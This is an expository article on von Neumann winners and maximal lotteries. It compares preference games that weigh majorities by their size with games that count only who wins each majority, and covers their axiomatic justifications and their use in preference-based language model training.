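# The von Neumann winner under majority margins and under majority signs

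## Preference games and the two ways to set their payoffs

A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over a set of options that no other distribution beats when people compare the options two at a time. The idea comes from voting theory, where the options are candidates. In language model training, the options are possible responses to a prompt, the voters are raters, and the distribution is a policy, which gives the model's probability of producing each response. Solving a game between two policies yields a von Neumann winner. The payoffs can record the size of each majority of raters, or only which response has the majority. Both versions have the same solution when one response beats all the others, but their solutions can differ when none does.

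### Raters, majorities and cycles

For a single prompt and a finite list of responses, the preference probability P(y over y') is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers response y to response y'. A rater with no preference counts half for each side, so P(y over y') and P(y' over y) sum to 1. The majority margin is the share of raters who prefer y minus the share who prefer y', or 2P(y over y') − 1. If 60 per cent prefer y and 40 per cent prefer y', the preference probability is 0.6 and the margin is 0.2. Unanimous preference for y gives a margin of 1, and a tie gives 0. Margins ignore how strongly raters feel, so a rater who finds y slightly better cancels out a rater who finds it appalling.

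A Condorcet winner is a response that wins a majority vote against every other response. It is the obvious response to aim for, but it may not exist. If one rater ranks three responses a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. This is a majority cycle, and it arises from adding up the votes even though each rater's ranking is consistent. Whichever response the model gives, a majority of the raters prefers another one.

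The usual way of training on comparisons fits a reward model that gives each response one score. These scores cannot reproduce a cycle, since a would have to score above b, b above c, and c above a. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason to drop the reward model and learn the pairwise preferences directly.

Majority votes can still narrow the choice when there is no Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside the set by majority. If a fourth response d loses to a, b and c, the Smith set contains only the three responses in the cycle, and we still have to choose among them.

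### A game between two policies

Two players each choose a policy. Each policy produces a response, a random rater compares the two, and the player whose response the rater prefers wins. Munos and colleagues write the first player's chance of winning as the average of P(y over y'), with y drawn from the first policy and y' from the second. They look for the policy with the highest chance of winning against its strongest opponent. If the payoffs are margins, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same responses available and exchanging their roles exchanges their payoffs.

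A pure strategy always gives the same response, and in a majority cycle every pure strategy loses to some reply. A mixed strategy can avoid this by randomising over responses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, a player who randomises optimally loses nothing by announcing the mixture in advance. Call V the best average payoff that a player can guarantee when announcing first. By symmetry, an opponent who announces first can also guarantee V, which limits the player to −V. Von Neumann's theorem makes V and −V equal, so V is 0. Some mixed strategy therefore guarantees an average payoff of at least zero, so no policy beats it. *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) gives this argument in two lines of algebra. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses the same fact to show that a von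 Neumann winner always exists, without assuming that preferences are transitive.

The guarantee holds on average. A response drawn from the policy may well lose to the response drawn against it.

A policy p is unbeaten exactly when, for every response y', the sum over y of p(y) times the payoff of y against y' is at least zero. Mixed opponents need no separate check, because the payoff against a mixed opponent is a weighted average of the payoffs against pure ones. These conditions are linear in p, so a linear program finds an unbeaten policy quickly. If there is a Condorcet winner, any policy that gives weight to other responses has a negative average payoff against it, so the only unbeaten policy is the one that always plays the Condorcet winner. This argument uses only the direction of each majority, not its size, so it holds for both sets of payoffs.

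With many prompts, each payoff is an average over prompts. A policy that can answer each prompt independently can solve each prompt's game separately, so one prompt is enough to explain the idea. Dudík and colleagues studied a harder version, in which the learner has a fixed class of policies (such as all decision trees of some kind) and the von Neumann winner is a distribution over whole policies.

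### Why P and 2P − 1 agree and the sign does not

The payoff table can contain either preference probabilities or margins without changing the optimal policy. For any pair of policies, the average preference probability equals one half plus half the average margin, so a policy wins at least half the time against every policy exactly when its average margin against every policy is at least zero. Only the value of the game changes, from 1/2 for probabilities to 0 for margins. Raw vote counts also give the same optimal policy, because counts and margins determine each other once the number of voters is known, as *Choosing from a weighted tournament* (De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon, 2000) points out. All of these are versions of the margin game, and its optimal mixed strategy is the margin policy.

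The sign game replaces each margin with +1, 0 or −1 according to which response the majority prefers, so a win by 51 to 49 has the same payoff as a win by 99 to 1. Unlike a change of units, this can reverse the result of a contest between two policies. For example, a policy might win 90 to 10 against some rival response with one third of its draws and lose 45 to 55 with the other two thirds. Its average margin is (0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1)/3, or +0.2, so it beats the rival in the margin game. Its average sign is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −1/3, so it loses to the same rival in the sign game.

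Frank and Lederer (2024), in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, describe the two solutions in terms of voters. Both descriptions compare an outcome drawn from the optimal policy with one drawn from any rival policy. In the margin game, the expected number of voters who prefer the optimal policy's outcome is at least as large as the expected number who prefer the rival's, so a random voter is at least as likely to prefer the optimal policy's outcome as to prefer the rival's. In the sign game, the same is true of a majority of voters.

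It is easy to mistake the margin game for the sign game because a single rater's verdict is already +1 or −1. Dudík and colleagues score each duel between two actions this way, but the entries of their "preference matrix" are expected outcomes, and the average of many ±1 verdicts is the margin. To get the sign game, one has to average over raters first and then take the sign. The notation of Dudík and colleagues adds to the confusion because P(a, b) stands for the margin and not for a probability, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

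### Five raters, worked through

The smallest useful example comes from Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*. Two raters rank three responses a, b, c. Two rank them b, c, a. One ranks them c, a, b. Counting heads gives a cycle:

| Comparison | Raters for and against | Preference probability | Margin in raters | Margin as a share | Sign |
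|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | +1 |
| b over c | 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.6 | +1 |
| c over a | 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | +1 |

The policy draws a, b and c with probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(c). In the sign game, against an opponent who always plays a, the policy wins when it draws c and loses when it draws b, so p(c) must be at least p(b). Similarly, p(a) must be at least p(c) against b, and p(b) must be at least p(a) against c. Together these conditions give p(c) ≥ p(b) ≥ p(a) ≥ p(c), so the sign policy draws each option with probability 1/3.

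In the margin game, it is simplest to measure payoffs in raters. Both margins involving a are 1, so the condition against a is still that p(c) is at least p(b). Against b, drawing a gains 1 and drawing c loses 3, so p(a) must be at least 3p(c). Against c, drawing b gains 3 and drawing a loses 1, so 3p(b) must be at least p(a). Together, these conditions give p(a) ≥ 3p(c) ≥ 3p(b) ≥ p(a), so the inequalities are again all equalities, and a is three times as likely as b or c. The margin policy therefore draws a, b and c with probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

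Each of these policies loses to some opponent in the other's game. If the uniform policy faces an opponent who always plays b, a random rater prefers the uniform policy's response with probability (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3, about 43 per cent. If the margin policy faces an opponent who always plays c, it loses the majority vote three fifths of the time (whenever it draws a), wins one fifth, and ties otherwise.

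The extra weight goes to a because the policy needs protection against b, and a is the only response that beats b. The large win over c gives b the most votes in total, with six across its two comparisons, against five for a and four for c. But that win helps only against an opponent who plays c, and an opponent who wants to avoid losing to b will seldom do that.

### A rule for any three-response cycle

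The same steps work for any margins. Let a beat b by a margin of u, b beat c by v, and c beat a by w, all positive. The three conditions are:

- against a: w·p(c) ≥ u·p(b)
- against b: u·p(a) ≥ v·p(c)
- against c: v·p(b) ≥ w·p(a)

Chaining the three inequalities gives p(c) ≥ (u/w)·p(b) ≥ (u/v)·p(a) ≥ p(c), so all three hold with equality, and p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = v : w : u. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The solution is unique because these ratios determine the probabilities.

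Two other published examples fit the rule. In Brandt's, a beats b with certainty, b beats c two times in three, and c beats a five times in six, so the margins are 1, 1/3 and 2/3. The rule assigns 1/3 to a, 2/3 to b and 1 to c. Dividing by their sum of 2 gives Brandt's probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people, with shares 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2. Each type has a strict preference on one pair of responses and is indifferent on the other two pairs. The margin on each pair is the share of the type with a preference on it, and the three margins form a cycle. Their solution gives one response a probability of 1/3 − ε and the other two 1/3 + ε/2 each. By the rule, the response with probability 1/3 − ε is the one absent from the pair on which the type with that share has its preference.

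In the sign game all three payoffs equal 1, so the rule gives each response in a three-response cycle a probability of 1/3, whatever the margins. The margin policy can put nearly all its probability on one response. If a beats b by 51 to 49, c beats a by 51 to 49, and b beats c by 97 to 3, the margins are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.94, and the margin policy plays a about 96 per cent of the time. Payoffs can also be set by other functions of the margin, and the same rule then applies to the transformed margins.

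With more than three responses, the rule no longer applies and the sign policy need not be uniform. But if no response beats all the others, the optimal strategy of the sign game still plays no response with probability above 1/3, as the abstract of *Probabilities within optimal strategies for tournament games* states. When there are no ties, this can be proved as follows. Suppose the sign policy plays x with probability p. Any response in an optimal mixture must break even against that mixture, so the responses that x beats and the responses that beat x each have total probability (1 − p)/2. Now let an opponent play only responses that beat x, mixed so that no response in that group beats the mixture on average. This opponent gains p from meeting x, at least breaks even against the responses that beat x, and loses at most (1 − p)/2 to the rest. No opponent can come out ahead of an optimal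 policy, so p is at most (1 − p)/2, and therefore at most 1/3.

The support of a policy is the set of responses it gives positive probability. The support of the sign policy is called the bipartisan set, and the support of the margin policy is called the essential set. De Donder and colleagues show that both sets lie inside the Smith set for votes without ties, so neither policy gives any probability to d, the response that loses to everything in the cycle.

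Ties can make the solution ambiguous. With an odd number of raters and no indifference, every payoff between two different responses is an odd whole number, whether the payoffs are margins counted in raters or signs (+1 or −1). Brandl and colleagues cite a theorem that a symmetric zero-sum game with such payoffs has exactly one optimal strategy, and that its support contains an odd number of responses. With ties, several policies can be optimal, and the essential set contains every response that any of them uses. This is rare in the margin game, where, as Brandt notes, the preference matrices with more than one solution have measure zero among all possible matrices.

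### Where the two games and their names come from

Germain Kreweras proposed a randomised Condorcet winner in a 1965 seminar volume and, according to Brandl and colleagues, considered the sign game. Peter Fishburn arrived at the idea independently and studied it in much more detail. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, used paired-comparison ballots to construct a maximal lottery, one that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery", from which the winner is drawn. Fishburn's definition covers a whole family of payoff functions, including those of the margin and sign games. Social choice theorists label the two kinds of lottery using Fishburn's earlier classification of voting rules by the information they need. C1 rules use only the direction of each majority, while C2 rules also use its size, so the sign policy is a C1 maximal lottery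 and the margin policy is a C2 maximal lottery. Without a label, "maximal lottery" usually means the C2 version.

Mathematicians and political scientists have also studied the sign game. In graph theory, a tournament is a record of who beats whom, with no ties, and the game on it is rock-paper-scissors with more objects. David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan proved in 1992 that the game has only one optimal strategy, and published further work on tournament games in 1995. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1993) proved uniqueness independently in *The Bipartisan Set of a Tournament Game*. The name "bipartisan", which Roger Myerson suggested, refers to the game's political interpretation, in which two competing parties each choose a platform. Laslier and Laslier (2018) give a compact modern account of the game in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*.

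De Donder and colleagues call the margin game the "plurality game" and compare it with the tournament game. They call its support the "weighted bipartisan set", a term from a 1994 paper by Laffond and co-authors. Bhaskar Dutta and Jean-François Laslier introduced another name for the support, "essential set", in 1999.

Dudík and colleagues came to the margin game from machine learning. They wanted a target for learning from duels that would exist even without a Condorcet winner, and they coined "von Neumann winner" for it. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, brought the term into reinforcement learning from human feedback, with preference probabilities as payoffs. They cite both Dudík and colleagues and Kreweras for the concept, although Brandl and colleagues list Kreweras on the sign side. Munos and colleagues, who first circulated Nash learning from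 human feedback in 2023, use the same payoffs and call the solution a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Their training method also penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy, the model before preference training, which changes the solution.

| | Margin game | Sign game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for y against y' | P(y over y'), or the margin 2P − 1 | +1, 0 or −1 |
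| Other name for the game | plurality game | tournament game |
| Optimal policy | margin policy, C2 maximal lottery, von Neumann winner | sign policy, C1 maximal lottery |
| Its support | essential set, weighted bipartisan set | bipartisan set |

Not every source follows these columns. Brandl and colleagues complain that the literature often ignores the difference between the variants. The older names are also easy to confuse, since the "game theory procedure" of Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover uses signs, while the "game theory method" of Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen uses margins. The term "bipartisan set" now needs particular care. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the margin game to pick out a top group of language models, without ranking them, and call the support of the game's solutions the bipartisan set. Electowiki's *Bipartisan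 set* entry quotes the 1993 abstract, which is about the sign game, but then gives instructions for computing the set from the matrix of margins. The payoff matrix is a safer guide than the name. If a narrow win and a landslide have different entries, the game is not the sign game.

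## The case for weighing majorities by their size

Defenders of the margin game first point to its guarantee that a randomly chosen rater will prefer the margin policy's response to any rival's at least half the time, counting a tie as half. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) presents this as the randomised counterpart of a Condorcet winner's majority over every rival. The sign policy lacks this guarantee, and in the five-rater example its response was preferred to b only 43 per cent of the time.

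But the sign policy also has a guarantee, which concerns majorities of voters instead of single voters, so the guarantee for margins is not enough to show that margins are better. Most of the case for margins rests on general conditions that a good voting rule should meet.

### Merging two groups of raters

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) considers rules that take the voters' rankings and return a policy (or several, if there are ties). Its first condition is population-consistency: if a rule selects the same policy for each of two separate groups, it must also select that policy for the two groups together. Otherwise, whoever runs the vote could influence the result by choosing how to divide the voters.

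The margin policy meets this condition because margins, counted in raters, add. If a beats b by 5 raters in one group and loses by 1 in the other, it wins by 4 when the groups merge. If a policy is unbeaten in both groups, its average margin against any response is at least zero in each. Its average margin in the merged group is the sum of the two, so it is unbeaten there as well.

Signs do not add across groups, because an option that beats another in one group and loses to it in the other can win, lose or tie overall, depending on the sizes of the two majorities. The following example has two groups of seven raters. Each policy is written as the probabilities of a, b and c, in that order.

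| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 3 raters a, b, c; 1 rater b, c, a; 3 raters c, a, b | 2 raters b, a, c; 3 raters a, c, b; 2 raters c, b, a | all 14 raters |
| Margin of a over b | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Margin of b over c | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Margin of c over a | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Sign policy | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Margin policy | 1/7, 1/7, 5/7 | 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 | 1, 0, 0 |

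Each group has a majority cycle, and the two cycles run in opposite directions. The sign policy is uniform in both groups. In the merged group, however, a beats b by 4 and c by 2, so a is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. This violates population-consistency, because the sign policy is the same for both groups but changes when they are merged. The margin policy also gives a all the probability in the merged group, but this does not violate population-consistency, because its policies for the two groups are different.

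Other ways of transforming the margins also violate population-consistency. In Fishburn's family of games, the payoff can be, for example, the cube of the margin, which gives large majorities extra weight. With cubing, this failure occurs only when there are at least four alternatives, as Brandl and colleagues note, while the sign game already fails with three.

Because margins are additive, a rater also does not lose by voting. Let p be the margin policy without a certain rater and q the margin policy once the rater joins. Before the rater joins, p at least breaks even against q, and afterwards q at least breaks even against p. The two totals differ only by the new rater's contribution, so that contribution cannot favour p. The rater is therefore at least as likely to prefer a draw from q to a draw from p as the reverse. Hervé Moulin showed that every deterministic rule that always elects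 Condorcet winners sometimes rewards a voter for not voting. *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory* (Brandl, 2018) lists this among three classic impossibility results that no longer hold when voters compare lotteries by which is likelier to give the outcome they prefer.

### Duplicated responses

Rules other than the margin policy also satisfy population-consistency. One is the Borda rule, which awards points for each position in a voter's ranking. Another is random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and returns that voter's favourite. Both violate a second condition, composition-consistency.

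Composition-consistency concerns sets of near-identical responses. A set of responses is a component if no rater ranks an outside response between any two of its members. Two paraphrases of the same answer might form a component. Composition-consistency requires that adding paraphrases of one response leave the probabilities of all other responses unchanged. It also requires the rule to divide a component's total probability among its members as it would if they were the only responses available.

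In the earlier example with five raters, the margin policy gave response a 3/5 and responses b and c 1/5 each. If two paraphrases replace a, and every rater ranks them side by side, b and c keep 1/5 each. The remaining 3/5 all goes to the paraphrase that the majority prefers to the other.

Brandl and colleagues prove that the margin policy is the only rule that satisfies both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the rule picks the preferred option when there is one voter and two options, that it rarely returns more than one policy, that the policies it returns form a convex set, and that it is continuous. They first show that the conditions force majority rule when there are only two options. For larger sets, they suppose that some rule returns a policy other than a margin policy. The conditions then imply that the rule also departs from margin policies in other electorates, and eventually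 that it returns two different policies throughout a region of electorates, which contradicts the assumption that it rarely returns more than one.

No deterministic rule can satisfy both conditions, even one that can declare ties. The theorem is therefore a reason to randomise as well as to use margins. Brandl and colleagues present it as one resolution of the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda, whose rule is population-consistent, and Condorcet, who wanted to elect the option that wins every majority vote.

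The second condition, though, does not favor either game over the other. A response outside a component has the same margin against every member of the component, and therefore the same sign, so the sign policy treats duplicates as well as the margin policy does. The argument against the sign policy thus rests on population-consistency and on the theorem's background assumptions.

The protection is also limited for language models, because their paraphrases are seldom exactly equivalent to every rater. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that adding an approximate duplicate can change the maximal lottery, however close the approximation.

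### An escape from Arrow's theorem

A second argument for margins does without population-consistency. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking meets three modest conditions:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between x and y depends only on how its members compare x and y.
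- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail.

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, keep these conditions but strengthen the last to anonymity, which means treating all voters alike. They let the group choose among all mixtures of the options, and they allow its preferences to be cyclic. Instead of transitivity, they assume that preferences are continuous, are preserved by mixing, and satisfy a technical symmetry condition. These assumptions guarantee that some mixture is at least as good as every other.

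The first theorem concerns individual voters. If any ranking of the options is allowed, Arrow's conditions can hold only if each voter prefers a mixture p to a mixture q exactly when a draw from p is more likely to beat a draw from q in the voter's ranking than to lose to it. The second theorem concerns the group. With at least five options, the only anonymous method that meets Arrow's conditions is to score every voter +1, 0 or −1 on each pair of options, according to which option the voter prefers, and add up the scores. The totals are the majority margins, and the group's favourite mixture is the margin policy.

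Brandl and Brandt illustrate the result with 100 delegates choosing among four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. D loses heavily to A and C but beats B by 10. The margin policy gives A and B a weight of 1/6 each, C a weight of 2/3, and D nothing. The sign policy would give A, B and C equal weights. If the policies are read as divisions of money, education would receive 25 per cent of the budget under the margin policy and 30 per cent under the sign policy. The margin policy does not change if the delegates withdraw D.

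Independence applies to the group's comparisons, not to the probabilities. If the delegates withdrew C, which is part of the cycle, A would beat both remaining proposals and its probability would rise from 1/6 to 1, but the group's preference between A and B would not change.

The sign game violates Arrow's efficiency condition, Pareto optimality for mixtures. It meets anonymity because it treats voters alike, and independence because the sign for a pair depends only on how voters compare that pair. By the uniqueness theorem, it therefore cannot also satisfy Pareto optimality for mixtures.

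This argument has a price, which is the way it makes voters compare mixtures. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, give the example of a voter who ranks four options a, b, c, d. This voter must be indifferent between getting b for certain and tossing a coin between a and d, however dreadful d may be. One person's preferences can even form a cycle:

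- p gives c for certain.
- q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5.
- r gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

The voter prefers p to q, since q gives the worse option d with probability 3/5. The voter also prefers r to p, since r gives the better option b with probability 3/5. But the voter prefers q to r, since q beats r whenever q gives a, which has probability 2/5, and loses only when q gives d and r gives b, which has probability 9/25. The three preferences therefore form a cycle.

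Brandl and Brandt accept the cycles. They argue that people often confuse transitivity with rationality, and they cite experiments by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna that found such cycles in real choices. They also acknowledge an asymmetry in their result, which is that Arrow's conditions rule out strengths for individual preferences but require them for the group's.

### Whether the axioms assume the answer

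Someone who favours the sign game can object that population-consistency assumes the conclusion. It requires results from separate groups to carry over to their union, and margins are quantities that add up across groups. If all that matters is who wins the vote of the whole electorate, what subgroups would have chosen is irrelevant. The two groups of seven agreed on the uniform policy only because each was deadlocked, and their deadlocks ran in opposite directions, so it seems reasonable for the deadlock to disappear when they vote together. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick also showed in 1978 that every deterministic rule that always elects Condorcet winners violates population-consistency, so the sign policy shares this violation with respected rules.

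The continuity assumption looks even more biased toward the margin policy, since it rules out the sign policy by itself. Suppose b clearly beats c, c clearly beats a, and a beats b by a single vote. The sign policy is then uniform, giving each alternative a probability of 1/3. If a and b tie instead, b still beats c, so any policy that uses c loses to b, and the probability of c falls to zero. Continuity requires that a policy selected at every margin approaching a tie also be among those selected at the tie, and the uniform policy is not. Under the margin policy, the probability of c is proportional to the margin between a and b, so it shrinks to zero as the tie approaches.

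Both points have decent replies. Population-consistency is defined in terms of outcomes, not margins, and rules as different as Borda and random dictatorship satisfy it, so it is not just a restatement of the margin game. The two-group example does not use continuity, so the sign policy would fail population-consistency even without that assumption. The rule that Brandl and colleagues give to show that continuity is needed still selects only margin policies, though it omits some when there are ties.

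The Arrow-style theorem is probably the better reply, because Pareto optimality is much harder to dismiss than population-consistency. A supporter of the sign game who accepts Pareto optimality has to reject either the theorem's account of how voters compare mixtures or its other requirements on the group's preferences. Neither would be unreasonable. The axioms show what someone gives up by choosing signs, but a person who never wanted those properties can accept the loss.

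### What happens when raters answer one at a time

A more practical argument, which needs no axioms, is that margins emerge on their own when single raters make single comparisons. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a random voter draws two balls and says which option is better. That option is the round's decision, and the voter relabels the losing ball with it before returning both balls to the urn. With a small probability, called the mutation rate, a random ball gets a random label instead, so that no option disappears for good.

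Suppose the balls labelled a and b make up shares p(a) and p(b) of the urn. A voter draws one of each with probability 2p(a)p(b). The voter turns b into a with probability P(a over b), and a into b with probability P(b over a). The expected net gain for a is therefore proportional to p(a)p(b) times the margin of a over b. An option spreads when its average margin against the urn's current contents is positive, and otherwise it declines.

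Brandl and Brandt prove that with a low enough mutation rate and enough balls, the contents of the urn stay close to the margin policy in almost all rounds, whatever the urn contained at the start. The winners of the rounds follow nearly the same distribution. In one simulation, 900 voters had a Condorcet winner among three options, and the urn held 50 balls. Only 160 of the voters had answered a question by round 177, and from then on at least 45 of the balls carried the Condorcet winner's label in all but three rounds.

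The process can be much slower when there is a cycle. For a four-option example whose margin policy is 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 0, the simulation used 50,000 balls and ten million rounds. If the mutation rate is too low for the number of balls, every ball in the urn can have the same label for long periods.

Brandl and Brandt note that the urn approaches the sign policy instead if the whole electorate votes on each pair of balls and the majority's choice replaces the loser. The electorate then acts like a single voter whose preferences are the majority relation. So the margin game corresponds to asking one person per comparison, and the sign game to holding a complete vote on each one. Collecting judgements from many people a few at a time therefore leads naturally to the margin policy, while reaching the sign policy takes extra work.

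### Maximal lotteries in language model training

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, extend this case to language models. They prove that the margin version of the maximal lottery solves the objective of Nash learning from human feedback, provided that the payoffs count an indifferent rater as half for each side. Given that condition, the proof only has to convert preference probabilities into margins.

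If the payoff counts only strict preferences, without adding half of the indifferent raters to each side, the two sides' payoffs no longer sum to a constant. Ordinary comparison data can already include these halves. Raters usually have to choose one of the two responses, and if indifferent raters choose at random, half of them end up on each side. How often raters select a response is then exactly the payoff required for the theorem. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that people may tend to pick whichever response they see first, so the order should be random. Halpern and colleagues state the same equivalence for a single prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty for leaving the reference policy.

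The experiments use Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, without instruction tuning. The prompt asks the model to name its favourite colour out of red, blue and green. For each test, Maura-Rivero and colleagues invented a population of voters and generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and a voter. They trained one copy of the model in the standard way, with a reward model fitted to the comparisons. They trained another by self-play, rewarding each sampled answer with the average share of voters who preferred it to the model's other samples. They did not penalise either copy for departing from the original model.

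In the first population, two voters rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. A majority ranks blue first, but red wins the most individual comparisons, with 7 against 6 for blue and 2 for green, because nobody ranks it last. The standard method gave nearly all the probability to red, and self-play gave nearly all of it to blue. The second test removed green. Self-play still chose blue, and now the standard method did too, so the presence of green, which hardly anyone wanted, had determined the standard method's choice between red and blue.

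The third population was a symmetric cycle, with one voter for each of the rankings red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green. Self-play produced each colour about a third of the time. The standard method settled on a single colour, which happened to be green in the reported run.

These results are evidence for preference games over a single reward score, but they are not evidence for the margin game over the sign game. Blue is a Condorcet winner in the first two tests, so both games select it. In the third, all three majorities are two to one, so both games select the uniform policy. Self-play was solving the margin game only because the payoffs were shares of voters. Rewarding each answer according to which colour the majority preferred would have had the same target in all three tests. The two games would have different solutions in a cycle whose majorities differ in size.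 With the rankings of the five raters from the earlier example, training on margins should produce *a* 60 per cent of the time, and training on signs should produce it only a third of the time.

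## The case for counting only who wins each majority vote

When all the raters vote between a response drawn from the sign policy and one drawn from any rival policy, the sign policy's response wins at least as often as it loses. Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-proofness of the randomized Condorcet voting system*, defines the majority as preferring one policy to another if it prefers the first policy's draw more often than the second's. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. A policy that plays x two thirds of the time and y one third loses to z in two votes out of three, so the majority prefers z to that policy. The majority prefers no policy to the uniform mixture of all three.

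Hoang calls the optimal mixture a randomized Condorcet winner and warns against confusing its guarantee with one about a random voter's preferences. The margin policy provides the guarantee about a random voter. Someone who prefers signs has to think that which of two responses wins the majority vote matters more than how many people voted for it.

### Two parties that want to win

Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton studied the sign game in 1993 with elections in mind. Two parties each choose a platform, and every voter supports the party whose platform they prefer. In their abstract, which Electowiki quotes, a player wins if and only if the player's outcome beats the opponent's. Parties that only want to win therefore play the sign game. If everyone votes, parties that want as many votes as possible play the margin game, because each vote one party gains is a vote the other loses.

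If the five raters from the earlier example are voters, a party that offers c loses to one that offers b by 4 votes to 1, and a party that offers b loses to one that offers a by 3 to 2. These defeats are equally bad for a party that only cares about holding office, but for one that cares about votes, the first is three times as bad because the margin is 3 votes instead of 1.

*Electoral competition* (Osborne 2025) considers two candidates who prefer winning to tying and tying to losing. In any Nash equilibrium where each candidate picks a definite position, both positions are Condorcet winners. So when there is no Condorcet winner, the candidates have to randomise. The value of a tie then matters, and in the sign game it is halfway between the values of a win and a loss. The bipartisan set consists of the platforms that an office-seeking party might adopt.

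The game that better describes real parties depends on the electoral system. Votes beyond a majority gain a party nothing in a winner-take-all contest, but they can bring it more seats under proportional representation. For language models, the choice of game depends on the developer's aim. A developer who must settle on one official answer by majority vote resembles the office-seeking party, while one who wants as many users as possible to prefer the model's answers resembles the vote-maximising party. Most chat products seem closer to the second case.

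### Why there is only one solution

If no vote is tied, the sign game has exactly one solution, and the solution uses an odd number of responses. Laslier and Laslier note that Fisher and Ryan proved uniqueness with linear algebra, while Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton used a direct parity argument, which is an argument about odd and even numbers. One version of it goes like this:

1. Suppose p and q are both optimal. Neither beats the other, so q's average payoff against p is zero. No single response has a positive payoff against p, so every response that q uses must have a payoff of exactly zero against p.
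2. Suppose also that p and q are different. List all the responses that at least one of them uses. By step 1, both policies break even against everything on the list. These break-even conditions are linear equations, so if we subtract a multiple of q from p, the resulting weights satisfy them too. Choose the multiple that makes the weight on one response zero. The other weights cannot all be zero as well, because p and q are different and each sums to 1.
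3. The equations have whole-number coefficients, so they also have a solution in whole numbers, some perhaps negative, with a zero in the same place. Halve all the weights repeatedly until at least one is odd.
4. Payoffs between different responses are odd, and multiplying a weight by an odd number leaves an odd weight odd and an even weight even. The break-even equation for a response x therefore requires the weights of all the other responses to have an even sum. So x's weight is odd if the total is odd, and even if the total is even. Since this is true of every x, the weights are all odd or all even. One of them is zero, so they are all even, which contradicts step 3.

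The same reasoning shows that the number of responses is odd. The unique solution can be written as whole-number weights with no common factor. These weights are either all even or all odd. They cannot all be even, so they are all odd, and so is their total. A sum of odd numbers is odd only when there is an odd number of them.

Hoang gives an example with five responses: x, y, z1, z2 and z3. Response x beats y, y beats all three z's, and all three z's beat x. The z's also form a cycle among themselves. The sign policy gives x and y a probability of 1/3 each and each z a probability of 1/9.

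The proof uses only one fact about +1 and −1, that they are odd, so uniqueness also holds when all the margins are odd. *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton, 1997) proves this general version. In the five-rater example, the margin policy's weights were 3, 1 and 1.

With an even number of raters, the sign game has a small advantage. Its solution is still unique as long as no vote is tied, but the margins are now even, and the margin game can have several solutions. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 raters, while a fourth response d loses to a and to b by 2 and beats c by 4. One solution to the margin game plays a, b and c with probability 1/3 each. Another plays a with probability 1/2 and c and d with probability 1/4 each. Only the first solves the sign game. Such cases are rare, so uniqueness is only a weak reason to prefer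 signs.

### Which responses the sign policy uses

The bipartisan set lies inside the uncovered set, as Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*. The uncovered set is a smaller set within the Smith set. It contains the responses that no other response covers, where one response covers another if it beats everything that the other beats.

To see why, suppose that a covers b and that the sign policy sometimes plays b. Then a beats b, since otherwise a would have to beat itself. Against each response the policy plays, a does at least as well as b, and it does better against b itself, where a wins and b only ties. Every response that an optimal policy plays wins as often as it loses against that policy, so b does too. Then a would win more often than it loses, which is impossible against an optimal policy.

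In a random tournament, where a fair coin decides each pairwise vote, the bipartisan set contains half the responses on average. Brandt and colleagues derive this from a symmetry. Reversing the result of every vote that involves a given response always changes whether that response is in the bipartisan set.

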